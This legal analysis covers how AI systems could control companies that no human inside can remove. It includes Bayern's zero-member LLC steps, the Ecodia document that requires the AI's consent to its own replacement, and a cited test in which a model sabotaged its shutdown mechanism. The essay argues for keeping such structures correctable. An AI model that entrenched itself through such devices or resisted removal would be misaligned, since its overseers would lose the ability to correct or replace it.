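The owners of an LLC, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement, a private document that they can write almost as they like. The agreement might pay a member according to a formula that only a computer calculates, and a court would enforce the result. Bayern argues that the agreement can likewise commit the company to buy whatever a program selects. The program gains no rights of its own, but under the agreement its output becomes the company's decision, provided that a court can later establish what the output was.

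This alone does not protect the program, because the members can amend the agreement. Bayern's procedure gets rid of the members:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves a company with no members.

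The result is a zero-member LLC, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. Nobody inside it can amend the operating agreement or remove the AI, but regulators and courts can still act against the LLC, as they can against any company.

The program doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a cloud computing broker and an escrow agent that holds money until a condition is met. The program does need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

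### Would the company survive?

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. According to Bayern in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, more than twenty states have based their LLC laws on this act. The act also lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes from this omission that a founder can extend the period or delete it, but that conclusion is disputed.

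That argument is strong on the wording of the uniform act. New York's statute looks generous but helps Bayern less. It lets an LLC continue for 180 days after losing its last member, or for "such other period" as the agreement provides. Bayern's own example of a company without members is one that keeps its employees at work while it chooses new members. The period gives the company time to find a replacement. An agreement that set it at ten thousand years would let the company never look for one, and a judge could reasonably refuse to read the statute as allowing that.

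Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in several online essays and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*, relying on the statutes' definitions. As Bayern recounts the argument, New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for companies without members. Virginia's law goes further by letting people create an LLC before it has any members, with no default deadline for adding one.

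Bayern has the better argument in this exchange, but it shows only that an LLC can exist without members. Lawyers already knew this from "shelf" companies, which they form in advance and keep until a client needs one. A statute that allows a company to exist temporarily without an owner doesn't clearly allow one that will never have an owner.

Scherer's broader objection was that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern replies with a story about a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot runs the LLC that owns it. Bayern asks what a court would do for the neighbors, since they have suffered no legal wrong and returning the house to the seller would give the seller a profit.

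The story is a good reason to leave a completed sale alone, but not to let the company keep operating. A judge could respect every past contract and still hold that the company must wind up its affairs. Bayern notes that winding up can take years and that software might run that stage too, but a company in liquidation is poorly suited to lasting control. The more serious problem is finding someone to bring the case, since the company has no members who could do so.

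German lawyers have debated memberless companies since 1915, without software in mind. A German company can lose its only member by accident, for example by inheriting that person's shares. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that most German scholars accept that such a company can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One reason these scholars give for the limit is that the company has nobody to make its decisions. Software would weaken that reason, but others remain, including the worry that founders would use memberless companies to evade the law on foundations.

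Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) also replies to Bayern, but argues that legislatures should ban these companies, mainly because they would be useful to criminals. In a passage that Bayern quotes, LoPucki warned that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. LoPucki's call for a ban is in some tension with Scherer's view that existing law already rules these companies out, since a ban would be unnecessary if courts were sure to reject them.

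Bayern accepts that legislatures can close the gap. A one-sentence amendment would dissolve every LLC soon after its last member leaves, regardless of its operating agreement. But the law of a company's home state governs its internal affairs, so founders could avoid the ban by forming the company in any state that hadn't passed it.

### Members who cannot interfere

Even a nationwide ban on memberless LLCs might change little. Bayern describes several ways to keep members in the company without letting them run it.

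| Arrangement | Humans left inside | What it takes to overrule the software |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-member LLC | None | Nobody inside can do it |
| Two LLCs that are each other's only member | None | A vote by the other LLC, which software also runs |
| A thousand scattered strangers | 1,000 | The agreement of 990 of them |
| Four allies of the project | 4 | All four, who have promised each other not to interfere |
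| One member who has promised not to amend | 1 | A release from the promise, or a breach of it |

In the version with a thousand members, any eleven can block a change. The founder pays twenty of them to vote no on everything, so the block would hold even if nine broke their word. A court can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but judges rarely do. A New York appeals court limited this remedy to companies that cannot operate effectively under their own agreements. A company that runs smoothly on software's decisions would have a good argument against dissolution, even if its members had not agreed on anything for years.

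The single-member version is the simplest and probably the most important in practice. Normally the sole member of an LLC can rewrite its agreement at any time, so an AI system running the company stays in charge only while that member allows it. A contract in which the member promises not to amend the agreement removes this check. Bayern asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

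An LLC whose member has promised not to remove the AI system differs a little from an LLC with no members, because someone has to enforce the promise. If the member made the promise to another person, that person can release the member, so two humans acting together can remove the system. If the member made it to the LLC, the AI system decides whether the company sues. The uniform act also allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments, and the outsider could be a second company run by software. Even then, the member could break the promise and argue about damages later, which nobody can do in a zero-member LLC.

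Scherer's arguments about memberless companies do not apply here, because the company always has a member. Requiring every LLC to have a human member would help only if the law also gave that person some power that no contract could take away.

Outsiders might never learn about any of this. Operating agreements are private, and the public filing has to include little more than a name, an address and an agent for receiving legal papers. Bayern adds that a dishonest founder could name a false member.

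### Two companies that claim an AI owner

In May 2026 the software developer Justice Conder announced that an AI agent called Manfred had formed its own company. According to Claw Times (2026), Manfred completed a federal tax form, received an employer identification number within seconds, opened an insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. JBizNews reports that the company is registered in Ohio. Claw Times concludes that the company "belongs to the agent itself".

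None of these steps would make Manfred an owner. A tax number identifies a taxpayer, and a bank account shows that a bank accepted a customer. An LLC's ownership depends on its operating agreement, and Claw Times doesn't cite one. Its account relies on statements by Conder, who claimed only that an agent had initiated and completed the formation of a company.

Reports also conflict about the human role in founding the company. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain vendor BlockEden.xyz, says no human signed the founding documents. According to Claw Times, however, the legal gap Manfred used requires a human to co-sign the first filing. If that person became the sole member and remains so, the company is an ordinary single-member LLC, and its owner can dismiss Manfred as manager at will. Manfred also runs on infrastructure from Conder's project, ClawBank, so Conder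 could probably stop it whatever the founding documents say.

Ecodia DAO LLC has published a much clearer claim. Its founding document, Ecodia (2026), records that Tate Donohoe, a 21-year-old developer in Queensland, Australia, formed the company in Wyoming on April 8, 2026 with an AI system called EcodiaOS. At first the software was to hold 51% and Donohoe 49%, and Donohoe was to have an absolute veto over five kinds of decision. An amendment the same day removed the veto, and another the next day gave the software 100% and made Donohoe its "Authorized Human Representative".

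If a new system replaces EcodiaOS, it inherits EcodiaOS's position only with "unanimous member consent". EcodiaOS is the only member, so on paper it has to approve its own replacement. Amending the document also requires unanimous consent, and the clause that imposes this requirement cannot be amended unless the company dissolves and starts again.

The document is inconsistent about Donohoe's remaining power. The second amendment still requires his agreement for major decisions, including dissolution, changes to the governance structure and contracts over $15,000. But another clause describes his role as "not a veto" and gives him no right to refuse to sign what EcodiaOS has authorized. Even on the reading that favors him, he can only block decisions, and he would need the software's agreement to dissolve the company or change who governs it. If he can't be reached for 72 hours in an emergency,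 EcodiaOS can make even major decisions without him when they are needed to protect the business.

It is doubtful whether any of this has legal effect. If software can't own property, the transfer to EcodiaOS may have failed and left Donohoe as a member, with a member's ordinary power to change the agreement. Alternatively, his membership may have ended without the software becoming a member. Ecodia would then have had no members since April 9, and Donohoe would have accidentally carried out the last step of Bayern's procedure. Wyoming's LLC law derives from the uniform act, and if the 90-day rule applied unchanged, the company would have dissolved in early July.

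In practice, Donohoe signs the company's filings, has access to its bank account, and can probably shut the software down whenever he likes, so EcodiaOS is unremovable only on paper. The document is still evidence of how easily a founder can give away the right to remove an AI, since Donohoe did it in two days.

### Laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four states that had enacted bans on legal personhood for AI by 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and it excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

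Other states were considering similar laws. Oklahoma's House approved one 94 to 2 in March 2026, and in late June The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* says these efforts conflict with a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for states to stop regulating AI on their own. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

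The Regulatory Review criticizes such laws for permanently settling a question about consciousness that science has left open. They also offer little protection against an unremovable AI controller, because Bayern's procedure never makes software a person. The LLC is the legal person, as every LLC already is, and the software only supplies its decisions. Tennessee, for example, denies personhood to AI, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites it alongside Wyoming as a state that recognizes companies governed "through a consensus algorithm".

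Oklahoma's bill might even protect some of these companies. According to BillTrack50, it does not affect any corporation or other legal entity that the law recognized as a person before November 1, 2026. An LLC that someone formed in October 2026 and handed over to software seems to fall under this exception.

Some bills go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, and Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also prevent them from being anyone's spouse. AI Frontiers reports that the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would stop AI from owning property or holding corporate office. Such a rule would defeat Ecodia's attempt to make software a member. It would not apply to a human director who votes as an AI system recommends, and it might not apply to an operating agreement that adopts a program's output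 without giving the program any title. It could also leave a company with no members if it cancels the software's membership without identifying who takes its place.

A better-targeted law would regulate who can replace a company's decision-maker instead of addressing AI consciousness or marriage. The personhood bans don't cover this, but some proposals for AI-run companies come closer to doing so.

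### An owner without a key

Fortune (2026), a July article co-written by Delaware's Secretary of State, describes a planned type of company that an AI agent would manage day to day. Each company would log its activities and have a single member, who would have to give it enough money to meet its obligations. A committee that includes the state's Attorney General and the Chief Justice of its Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit to a supervised trial. Requiring a member rules out Bayern's zero-member version. But the member can be "a person or an entity", so unless the committee objects, it could be another company run by software.

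Arbel and colleagues avoid that gap by requiring their proposed company, the A-corp, to have identifiable human owners. The owners give an AI manager a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. An action legally counts as the company's only if it carries a valid signature. The manager can spend money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It can also issue weaker keys to other AI systems, such as one that authorizes purchases up to $100, and cancel them later. A public registry lets a bank check each signature within a fraction of a second.

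The design would improve accountability. Today a victim may be unable to tell which of many interacting AI systems caused a loss or whom it was working for. A signature would identify the company, and the registry would identify its owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect managers to guard their keys, because an AI system that gives broad powers to another system with different goals could lose the resources it needs for its own goals.

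The proposal includes no procedure for the owner to take back the master key. It relies on an assumption, in a footnote, that an owner unhappy with the AI manager could withdraw the company's assets as dividends and wind the company up. But under the proposal's own rule, a payment without a valid signature is not the company's act, and the manager holds the signing key. Read literally, that rule means the owner cannot remove the manager without its cooperation. The registry could solve this by replacing the key at the owner's request, but the proposal would have to give it that power.

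The AI manager might also resist removal. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. They hope A-corps will reduce such behavior, because the company and its property survive when one AI system replaces another. An AI system whose goals are tied to the company therefore has less reason to fight its own replacement. But it would have more reason to fight the winding up of the company, which is the only remedy they describe for the owner.

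### A human above the AI's company

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) is much clearer about who can remove the AI. In its proposed structure, an AI system runs an operating company day to day, and a holding company owns that company and serves as its director. A human controls the holding company, which can veto decisions and shut the system down. Delaware would not allow this structure because Section 141(b) bars companies from serving as directors. Brensing is preparing a trial in Cyprus, which does allow it, and prefers Europe for its flexible company law and its tradition of acting early on uncertain risks.

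The plan would also suspend the AI system's independence at once after a crime, a human rights violation, a serious security breach or unexplained departures from the company's stated purpose, and the holding company would take over. Persistent losses or repeated complaints would lead to a review. Outside auditors would check the company every year, and secure logs would record its important decisions.

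| | A-corp | Holding and operating companies |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Identifiable humans | A holding company that a human controls |
| Who runs the business | AI systems with signing keys | An AI system under the holding company's direction |
| How to replace the AI | Not specified | The holding company takes direct control |
| Main safeguard | Liability and loss of assets | Veto, shutdown and suspension |

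Brensing's design clearly handles removal better. It uses the ordinary chain of command in company law, so the human can act without the AI system's signature. A bank that receives conflicting instructions can look up who the director is. Arbel and colleagues' proposal is more useful for tracing responsibility among large numbers of AI systems, and a company could combine their registry with Brensing's holding company.

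Brensing doesn't want removal to be too easy, though. The plan aims more at cooperation between humans and AI than at control, and it is meant to ensure that arbitrary shutdowns would harm the holding company's reputation and legal position. Half of the operating company's profits would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the recognition of artificial entities. These terms protect the project from an owner who wants to take its money, but they also give the person in charge reasons to hesitate when the evidence of trouble is unclear.

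The suspension events have a similar weakness. Brensing calls some of them automatic, but someone must decide whether a departure from the company's purpose was unexplained or a breach was serious, and that decision ultimately falls to the human who controls the holding company. If that person has approved the system's proposals for years without reading them, the veto protects the company no better than the vote of a director who always follows the system's advice.

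## What can courts do about a controller that nobody inside can remove?

If nobody inside a company can remove its controller, or the only person with that power never uses it, someone has to ask a court to intervene. Delaware's courts can impose remedies that range from making a controller repay money to dissolving the company. But the stronger remedies have narrow conditions, most of which lawmakers wrote for companies that are deadlocked or breaking the law. Those conditions are rarely met when the controller has most of the votes and the business is lawful and profitable.

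This table runs roughly from the weakest remedy to the strongest. Most of the conditions come from the Delaware Code.

| Remedy | Who can ask for it | Condition | Effect on a controller with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages or an injunction | The company, or a stockholder on its behalf | A breach of fiduciary duty | Pays or gives up a deal, but keeps the votes |
| An order to hold an election | Any stockholder or director | The annual meeting is 30 days overdue, or 13 months have passed if no date was set | Wins the election |
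| Judicial removal of a director | The company, or a stockholder on its behalf | An earlier conviction or judgment, bad faith, and a threat of irreparable harm | Loses a board seat, but keeps the votes |
| A custodian | Any stockholder | Deadlock, or an abandoned business | Usually none, since a majority can break a deadlock |
| Dissolution of a joint venture | Either of two equal owners | They disagree about whether to continue | None, since the owners must be equal |
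| Forfeiture of the charter | The state attorney general | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | Loses the company |

### A board against its controller

A stockholder who thinks a controller has cheated the company can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XIII. Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders* normally requires the stockholder to have owned shares at the time of the disputed transaction.

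Courts can also refuse to recognize shares that directors issued to protect themselves. In *Johnston v. Pedersen* (2011), directors issued preferred stock and then argued that nobody could replace them without the preferred holders' consent. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that the directors honestly believed they were helping the company but had designed the stock to stop a rival group from winning a proxy contest. The court disregarded the preferred holders' veto, so the rivals' written consents had validly elected a new board.

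That remedy works against directors who misuse their powers. It is harder to stop a controller who is about to use valid votes, as the directors of CBS found in May 2018. By then Shari Redstone controlled her family's 80% of the votes through National Amusements (NAI), which owned about 10% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which NAI also controlled. On May 13, a committee of five independent directors decided the merger would be bad for every stockholder except NAI. They feared she would replace the board to force it through.

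The committee responded with a plan to dilute her voting power. CBS would give new voting shares to all its shareholders, including holders of its non-voting stock, in proportion to what they already owned. Suppose a company has ten voting shares and ninety non-voting shares, and its controller owns eight voting shares and two non-voting ones. The controller has 80% of the votes but owns 10% of the company. If every share receives one new voting share, the controller has 18 of 110 votes, or about 16%, and still owns 10% of the company. CBS's plan would have cut NAI's share of the votes to about 17%.

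The directors sued on May 14, asking the court to stop NAI from changing the board or the bylaws before they could vote. About an hour before the hearing on May 16, NAI told the court that it had already amended the bylaws. The amended bylaws required 90% of the directors to approve a dividend at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. CBS had fourteen directors, so thirteen had to agree, and three of the fourteen were NAI's. NAI could amend the bylaws quickly because Delaware lets holders of enough votes act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the charter provides otherwise.

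In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al.*, Bouchard (2018) refused the order the next day. He accepted that the directors had a plausible claim against Redstone, particularly because CBS had told investors for years that its board was independent. But he thought a court could repair any harm later by cancelling the bylaw, restoring any directors NAI had improperly removed, or reviewing the merger.

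Bouchard also found precedents on both sides. In a 2002 case, a board had hidden from its controller a plan to destroy his voting control, and the court held that he was entitled to a chance to use his votes first. In a 1994 case, another judge had left open the possibility that a board could dilute a controller who was about to exploit the other stockholders. Bouchard had less than a day to decide and did not settle the conflict. A board would find it hard to dilute a controller who is allowed to act first.

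The Associated Press (2018) reported that every director not affiliated with NAI approved the dividend. The dividend could not take effect without a court's approval, and NAI said it would block the move. The parties had settled by October 2018, when Kotler and McDonald (2018) analyzed the dispute in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019.

Bouchard's confidence in later remedies is reasonable for a bylaw, which a judge can easily cancel. It is less convincing for a completed merger, because a court can hardly separate two companies once they have combined staff and contracts. Under the case, boards can in theory dilute a dangerous controller, but they have no reliable way to do it in time.

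### Elections and judicial removal

A court order to hold an overdue election helps against directors who would lose it, but not against a controller like NAI, which has the votes to win. A director or officer who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt, but the company itself can be fined at most $5,000.

Section 225(c) lets the Court of Chancery remove a director, but only after a court in an earlier case has convicted the director of a felony connected with the job or ruled on the merits that the director was disloyal to the company. In a second case, the Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that the company faces irreparable harm if the director stays.

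A stockholder probably can't prove a director's disloyalty and seek the director's removal in the same suit. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* describes a 2012 case, *Shocking Technologies v. Michael*, in which the judge seriously doubted that the court had any power to remove a director without an earlier conviction or judgment. A settlement would not normally count as such a judgment. Goosehead's founders, for example, settled the suit over their contract, so that case produced no finding of disloyalty.

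The bad-faith requirement also excludes directors like those in *Johnston*, who breached their duty of loyalty while honestly believing what they said they believed. The section covers only directors, not officers or stockholders, and it leaves open whether stockholders may re-elect a director who was removed. Even if they may not, a founder with 60% of the votes who lost a board seat this way could elect an ally to fill it.

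### Selling a company to separate its owners

Courts have gone furthest in cases of deadlock. The translation company TransPerfect had more than 3,500 employees but only two directors, its founders Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe. Elting held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother held one, which he treated as his own.

*Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017) recounts the findings of the trial judge, again Bouchard, after six days of evidence. Shawe had secretly read Elting's emails, including thousands to and from her lawyers, and falsified company records to keep her from reviewing them. Elting had refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. The company was still profitable, but employees were leaving because of the feud. It had made no acquisitions since 2013, although these had typically brought in about a sixth to a fifth of its annual revenue.

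Bouchard first appointed a custodian to mediate, then delayed his ruling for two months while the founders negotiated. When that failed, he considered three options. Doing nothing would trap Elting, because Shawe's behavior made outsiders unlikely to pay a fair price for her shares. Appointing a third director to break ties might require the court to supervise the company for decades, because both founders were fairly young. He therefore ordered the custodian to sell the company, which he called a last resort.

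The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order to sell the company, with one justice dissenting over whether the statute allowed it. Under the statute, a custodian's job is to continue the business, "except when the Court shall otherwise order". A 2018 law review article named after the case, *Shawe v. Elting*, argues that the majority was wrong, partly because it read the requirement of irreparable harm too broadly. The objection is serious because the power to sell a profitable company against an owner's wishes is a very strong one. But mediation had already failed to end the feud, and nobody had a better way to end it.

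The custodian ran what the Delaware Courts opinion on the sale calls a "modified auction", in which either founder could find investors and bid. Shawe fought the process with further lawsuits against Elting, her husband, her advisers and the custodian. According to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018), Bouchard approved the sale in February 2018 and the Supreme Court affirmed it in May, almost four years after Elting had first asked for a sale. Shawe won the auction. The court's strongest intervention separated the founders and got Elting paid, but it gave sole control to Shawe, whose conduct the court had criticized most.

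Custodians are little use against the most secure controllers. Elting could get one only because she owned half the company. If Shawe had held 51 shares and she had held 49, he could have elected the whole board, and there would have been no deadlock. Even if his conduct had been just as bad, she would have had to prove a breach of duty and could have won only damages or an injunction.

### Ending the company

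The Delaware Code also lets either owner of a joint venture ask the court to dissolve the company if they can't agree on its future. The company must have exactly two stockholders who own half each. Even TransPerfect did not clearly qualify, because the mother held a single share. Other companies normally need a board resolution and a stockholder vote to dissolve, and a controller can block both.

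The attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter without needing any votes. According to Counsel Stack's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, section 284 lets the court do so if the company has abused, misused or failed to use its powers. The Delaware Constitution reserves these cases for the attorney general, so a stockholder or victim can only ask that office to act.

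Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) says courts use this remedy rarely, when an organization's crimes are severe and continual. Its example is Backpage.com, a classified advertising site that repeatedly carried ads for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware acted in November 2018, seven months after federal authorities seized the site. Entrenchment alone would almost certainly not qualify, because Delaware's statutes permit super-voting shares and veto contracts. Attorneys general have much more power over charities, which is why they matter at OpenAI.

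Disobeying a court order is an easier ground for intervention. If a company fails to obey any Delaware court order in time, the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes over the company or its assets. If the company ignores a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty, for 30 days, the attorney general must sue on request and the court must order the company's charter forfeited. These rules strengthen even a weak order, because a controller who can accept a $5,000 fine can't accept a receiver.

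### What Delaware changed in 2025

Damages and injunctions are the only remedies on the list that stockholders can ordinarily use against a majority controller, and Delaware has recently made them harder to get. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that under Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, approval by either independent directors or the other stockholders usually protects a controller's deal. Controllers previously needed both approvals, and they still do when they buy out all the other stockholders.

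The law also makes it harder to challenge the directors who give the approval. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, the Delaware Code requires courts to presume that the director is disinterested. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise. Showing that the controller nominated or voted for the director is not enough.

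A stockholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law soon afterwards. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, he alleged that Clearway's chief executive and majority stockholder had made it overpay for an asset. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and had destroyed existing claims by applying the new rules to past deals. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear these cases, that the legislature had changed only the standard for deciding them, and that the stockholder had no right to expect the old standard to continue.

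The DealLawyers.com post *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) notes that academics had made the first argument before the law passed. The court's answer is sound as constitutional law, since legislatures have always been able to change what counts as a breach. But it is less reassuring to stockholders, because a court that can hear their claim but must reject it protects them no more than one that can't hear it.

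Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says that many people saw the law as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving after recent court decisions. Potter Anderson, a law firm that defended the law for the state, adds that officials wanted to protect the revenue Delaware gets from company fees. A better argument for the law than revenue is that an honest committee can bargain well without a stockholder vote, and requiring both steps for every deal adds cost and gives lawyers more to sue over.

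The protection is not automatic. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a court refused to dismiss a case early under the new rules. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* concludes from the case that boards need a careful process and accurate disclosure to benefit from those rules.

The 2025 law makes it easier for controllers to profit from their position, but an exception preserves the courts' power to issue injunctions against devices meant to deter, delay or prevent a change in the board or in control of the company. A stockholder facing a dead-hand pill or a bylaw like AIM ImmunoTech's can therefore still ask a court to block it.

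The other is a new definition of a controlling stockholder. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now qualifies only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial power equivalent to majority control. An investor with 30% of the votes and a contract granting many vetoes would fall outside the definition and might owe the other stockholders no duty of loyalty. Section 122(18) had authorized such contracts a year earlier. Together, Section 122(18) and the new definition let someone hold a great deal of power over a company without the duties that used to come with it.

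The 2025 law may also make it harder for courts to remove directors. Removal depends on an earlier ruling that the director was disloyal, and a deal that meets the law's new conditions will rarely lead to such a ruling.

### Leaving for another state

Controllers can also change which rules apply by reincorporating the company in another state. Texas passed a law in May 2025 that lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, up to 3% of its shares, for stockholders who want to bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of stock, so only a few very large investors could sue alone. Many of them hold shares through index funds and rarely sue.

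Supporters of such thresholds can reasonably ask why someone with a tiny stake should be able to start a multibillion-dollar dispute. A man with nine Tesla shares brought the case in which a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, worth up to $56 billion, in 2024, though the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. But derivative suits are supposed to recover money for the whole company, and whether a controller took that money does not depend on who sues. A threshold of $1 million would have kept out holders with trivial stakes without excluding nearly everyone.

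In *Maffei v. Palkon* (February 2025), the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier for companies to leave Delaware. Greg Maffei controlled the travel company TripAdvisor through a parent company, and the boards of both companies decided to turn them into Nevada corporations. Maffei's votes were enough to pass the change. Stockholders argued that he and the directors would benefit personally, because Nevada law makes it harder to hold them liable. The trial judge, Laster, agreed that this could be a conflict of interest and that the defendants might have to prove the move was fair.

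The Supreme Court reversed. Nobody had alleged that the directors were escaping an existing lawsuit or planning a particular deal, so the court found the benefit of lower future liability too speculative to count and deferred to the boards' judgment. The best argument for this result is that judges are badly placed to decide whether Nevada's law is worse for investors than Delaware's, since lower liability may also reduce costs and encourage bolder decisions.

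Under the ruling, a controller who moves the company to another state before doing anything wrong still benefits from that state's rules from then on, and stockholders who voted against the move have to accept those rules or sell. Making Delaware's law stricter would not close this gap, because it would give controllers another reason to leave. Fenwick's *Open for Business* describes the state's recent rulings and legislation as protecting its reputation with businesses amid fears of such departures.

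### Orders that an AI can't obey

All of these remedies end with an order to a person or a company. A judge can't fine an AI system, jail it for contempt or disqualify it from office, because it is legally a tool. If an AI system controls a company, the court has to direct the order to someone else who can carry it out.

If nobody can find a director or agent of a Delaware corporation to receive the court papers, a claimant can still start a case by delivering them to the Secretary of State. If the corporation ignores the resulting judgment, the court can appoint a receiver, who becomes its lawful decision-maker regardless of what its software does.

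The receiver then needs practical control. A bank can help most, because it knows who its customer is and would risk serious penalties by paying out money against a court order. The company that hosts the AI system can reset passwords or switch off the computers. Injunctions generally also bind people who know about them and actively help someone break them, so a host that kept the system running after a warning could face penalties too. But copies of the system might be running in other countries, where the receiver would need help from local courts.

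Courts could also act through a corporation's human directors. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on advice from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes those experts as persons, so a director who simply followed an AI system might not be protected. The director could argue that an officer had presented the system's advice, or that its output was a company record. A few rulings against such directors would probably make others more cautious, but would have less effect if an AI-run company owned most of the corporation's shares and could replace cautious directors.

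A zero-member LLC has no members to sue it, so only creditors, people it has injured and the attorney general could bring a case. The attorney general can also ask a court to cancel an LLC's right to exist. If the company pays its bills and does no obvious harm, no one may have both a reason and a right to sue.

Bouchard's reasoning in the CBS case would also be riskier to apply to an AI controller. He let NAI act first because he expected to be able to undo the damage, and he could rely on the Redstones to obey him. NAI took about two days to respond to the directors' lawsuit, but software running a controlling company could send an electronic consent, which Delaware accepts, within seconds of learning about a suit. A judge who doubted that a controller would obey a later order should be much more willing to grant a restraining order at the start, and to address it to the banks and hosts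 as well.

### Control that nobody can change

The hardest case is software that even its makers can't alter. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Its developers can keep the power to update it or give that power up permanently. If they give it up, the program keeps running as written for as long as the blockchain does.

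A federal appeals court considered such programs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Tornado Cash mixed its users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders could not trace it. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Six users sued. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person had an interest, so the court had to decide whether the programs were property.

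The Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property. Property is something a person can own, and owners can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody, including the developers who wrote them, could keep anyone from using these programs. The Treasury had therefore exceeded its powers by sanctioning them. The judges acknowledged the danger but said that updating the law was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

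The decision interpreted one sanctions law and did not make software immune from regulation. Prosecutors had already charged two of Tornado Cash's developers personally in 2023. But the ruling gives developers a reason to give up control completely. If Tornado Cash's developers had kept the power to change the programs, the government would have had a much better argument that the programs were property, and a court could have ordered the developers to use that power.

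An AI model runs on ordinary computers, so a court can at least look for the host. Assets held for the AI in an unchangeable smart contract pose a greater risk. Suppose an AI-run company keeps $50 million in cryptocurrency in such a contract, which pays out only on the AI system's digital signature. A court could order the company to pay its creditors and appoint a receiver if it refused. The receiver would have a legal right to the money but could not move it without the AI system's signing key.

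Delaware lets corporations keep their stock records on a blockchain, but in a dispute over an election, the Court of Chancery can still decide who has the right to vote the stock. If the software recorded one owner and the court recognized another, the directors whom the court recognized would run the company. Unchangeable software can therefore lock up money more securely than it can lock up control of a corporation.

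Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralized autonomous organizations, which are companies that can use smart contracts to make decisions, allowed an algorithmically managed one to form only if someone could update its smart contracts. This is a sensible rule because a judge who finds that a program is harming people can order whoever holds the update key to change it.

However, the rule did not specify who should hold that key. Ecodia's founding document requires the AI system's consent to its own replacement. A smart contract on the same terms could be updated, but only with the controller's consent.

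## How can an AI-controlled structure be written so that it stays correctable?

A structure is correctable if someone independent of its controller can remove the controller, replace it or give it new instructions. Ecodia's founding document openly fails this test. Most documents that fail do so less obviously, by keeping a power of removal but adding a veto, a voting threshold or a cost that makes it useless. The court cases and company charters that contain these devices suggest seven rules for drafting a structure that an AI system will run.

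### Seven drafting rules

1. Removing the controller never requires its own vote. At SpaceX, nobody can dismiss Elon Musk without a majority of the special shares, most of which he holds. An AI system can't own shares, but it can decide how an LLC votes them, so those shares should carry no vote on the system's future.

2. The controller does not choose the people who can remove it. Toll Brothers' directors could approve their own successors for ten years, and a Delaware judge let a stockholder's challenge to this go ahead. An AI system that shortlists board candidates and writes the directors' briefings has some of the same power, even if no document grants it.

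3. Each new board has every power its predecessor had. *Quickturn* established this in Delaware, but the state's 2024 law on stockholder contracts may have opened a way around it. Such a contract can't contradict the charter, so the charter is the safest place for this rule.

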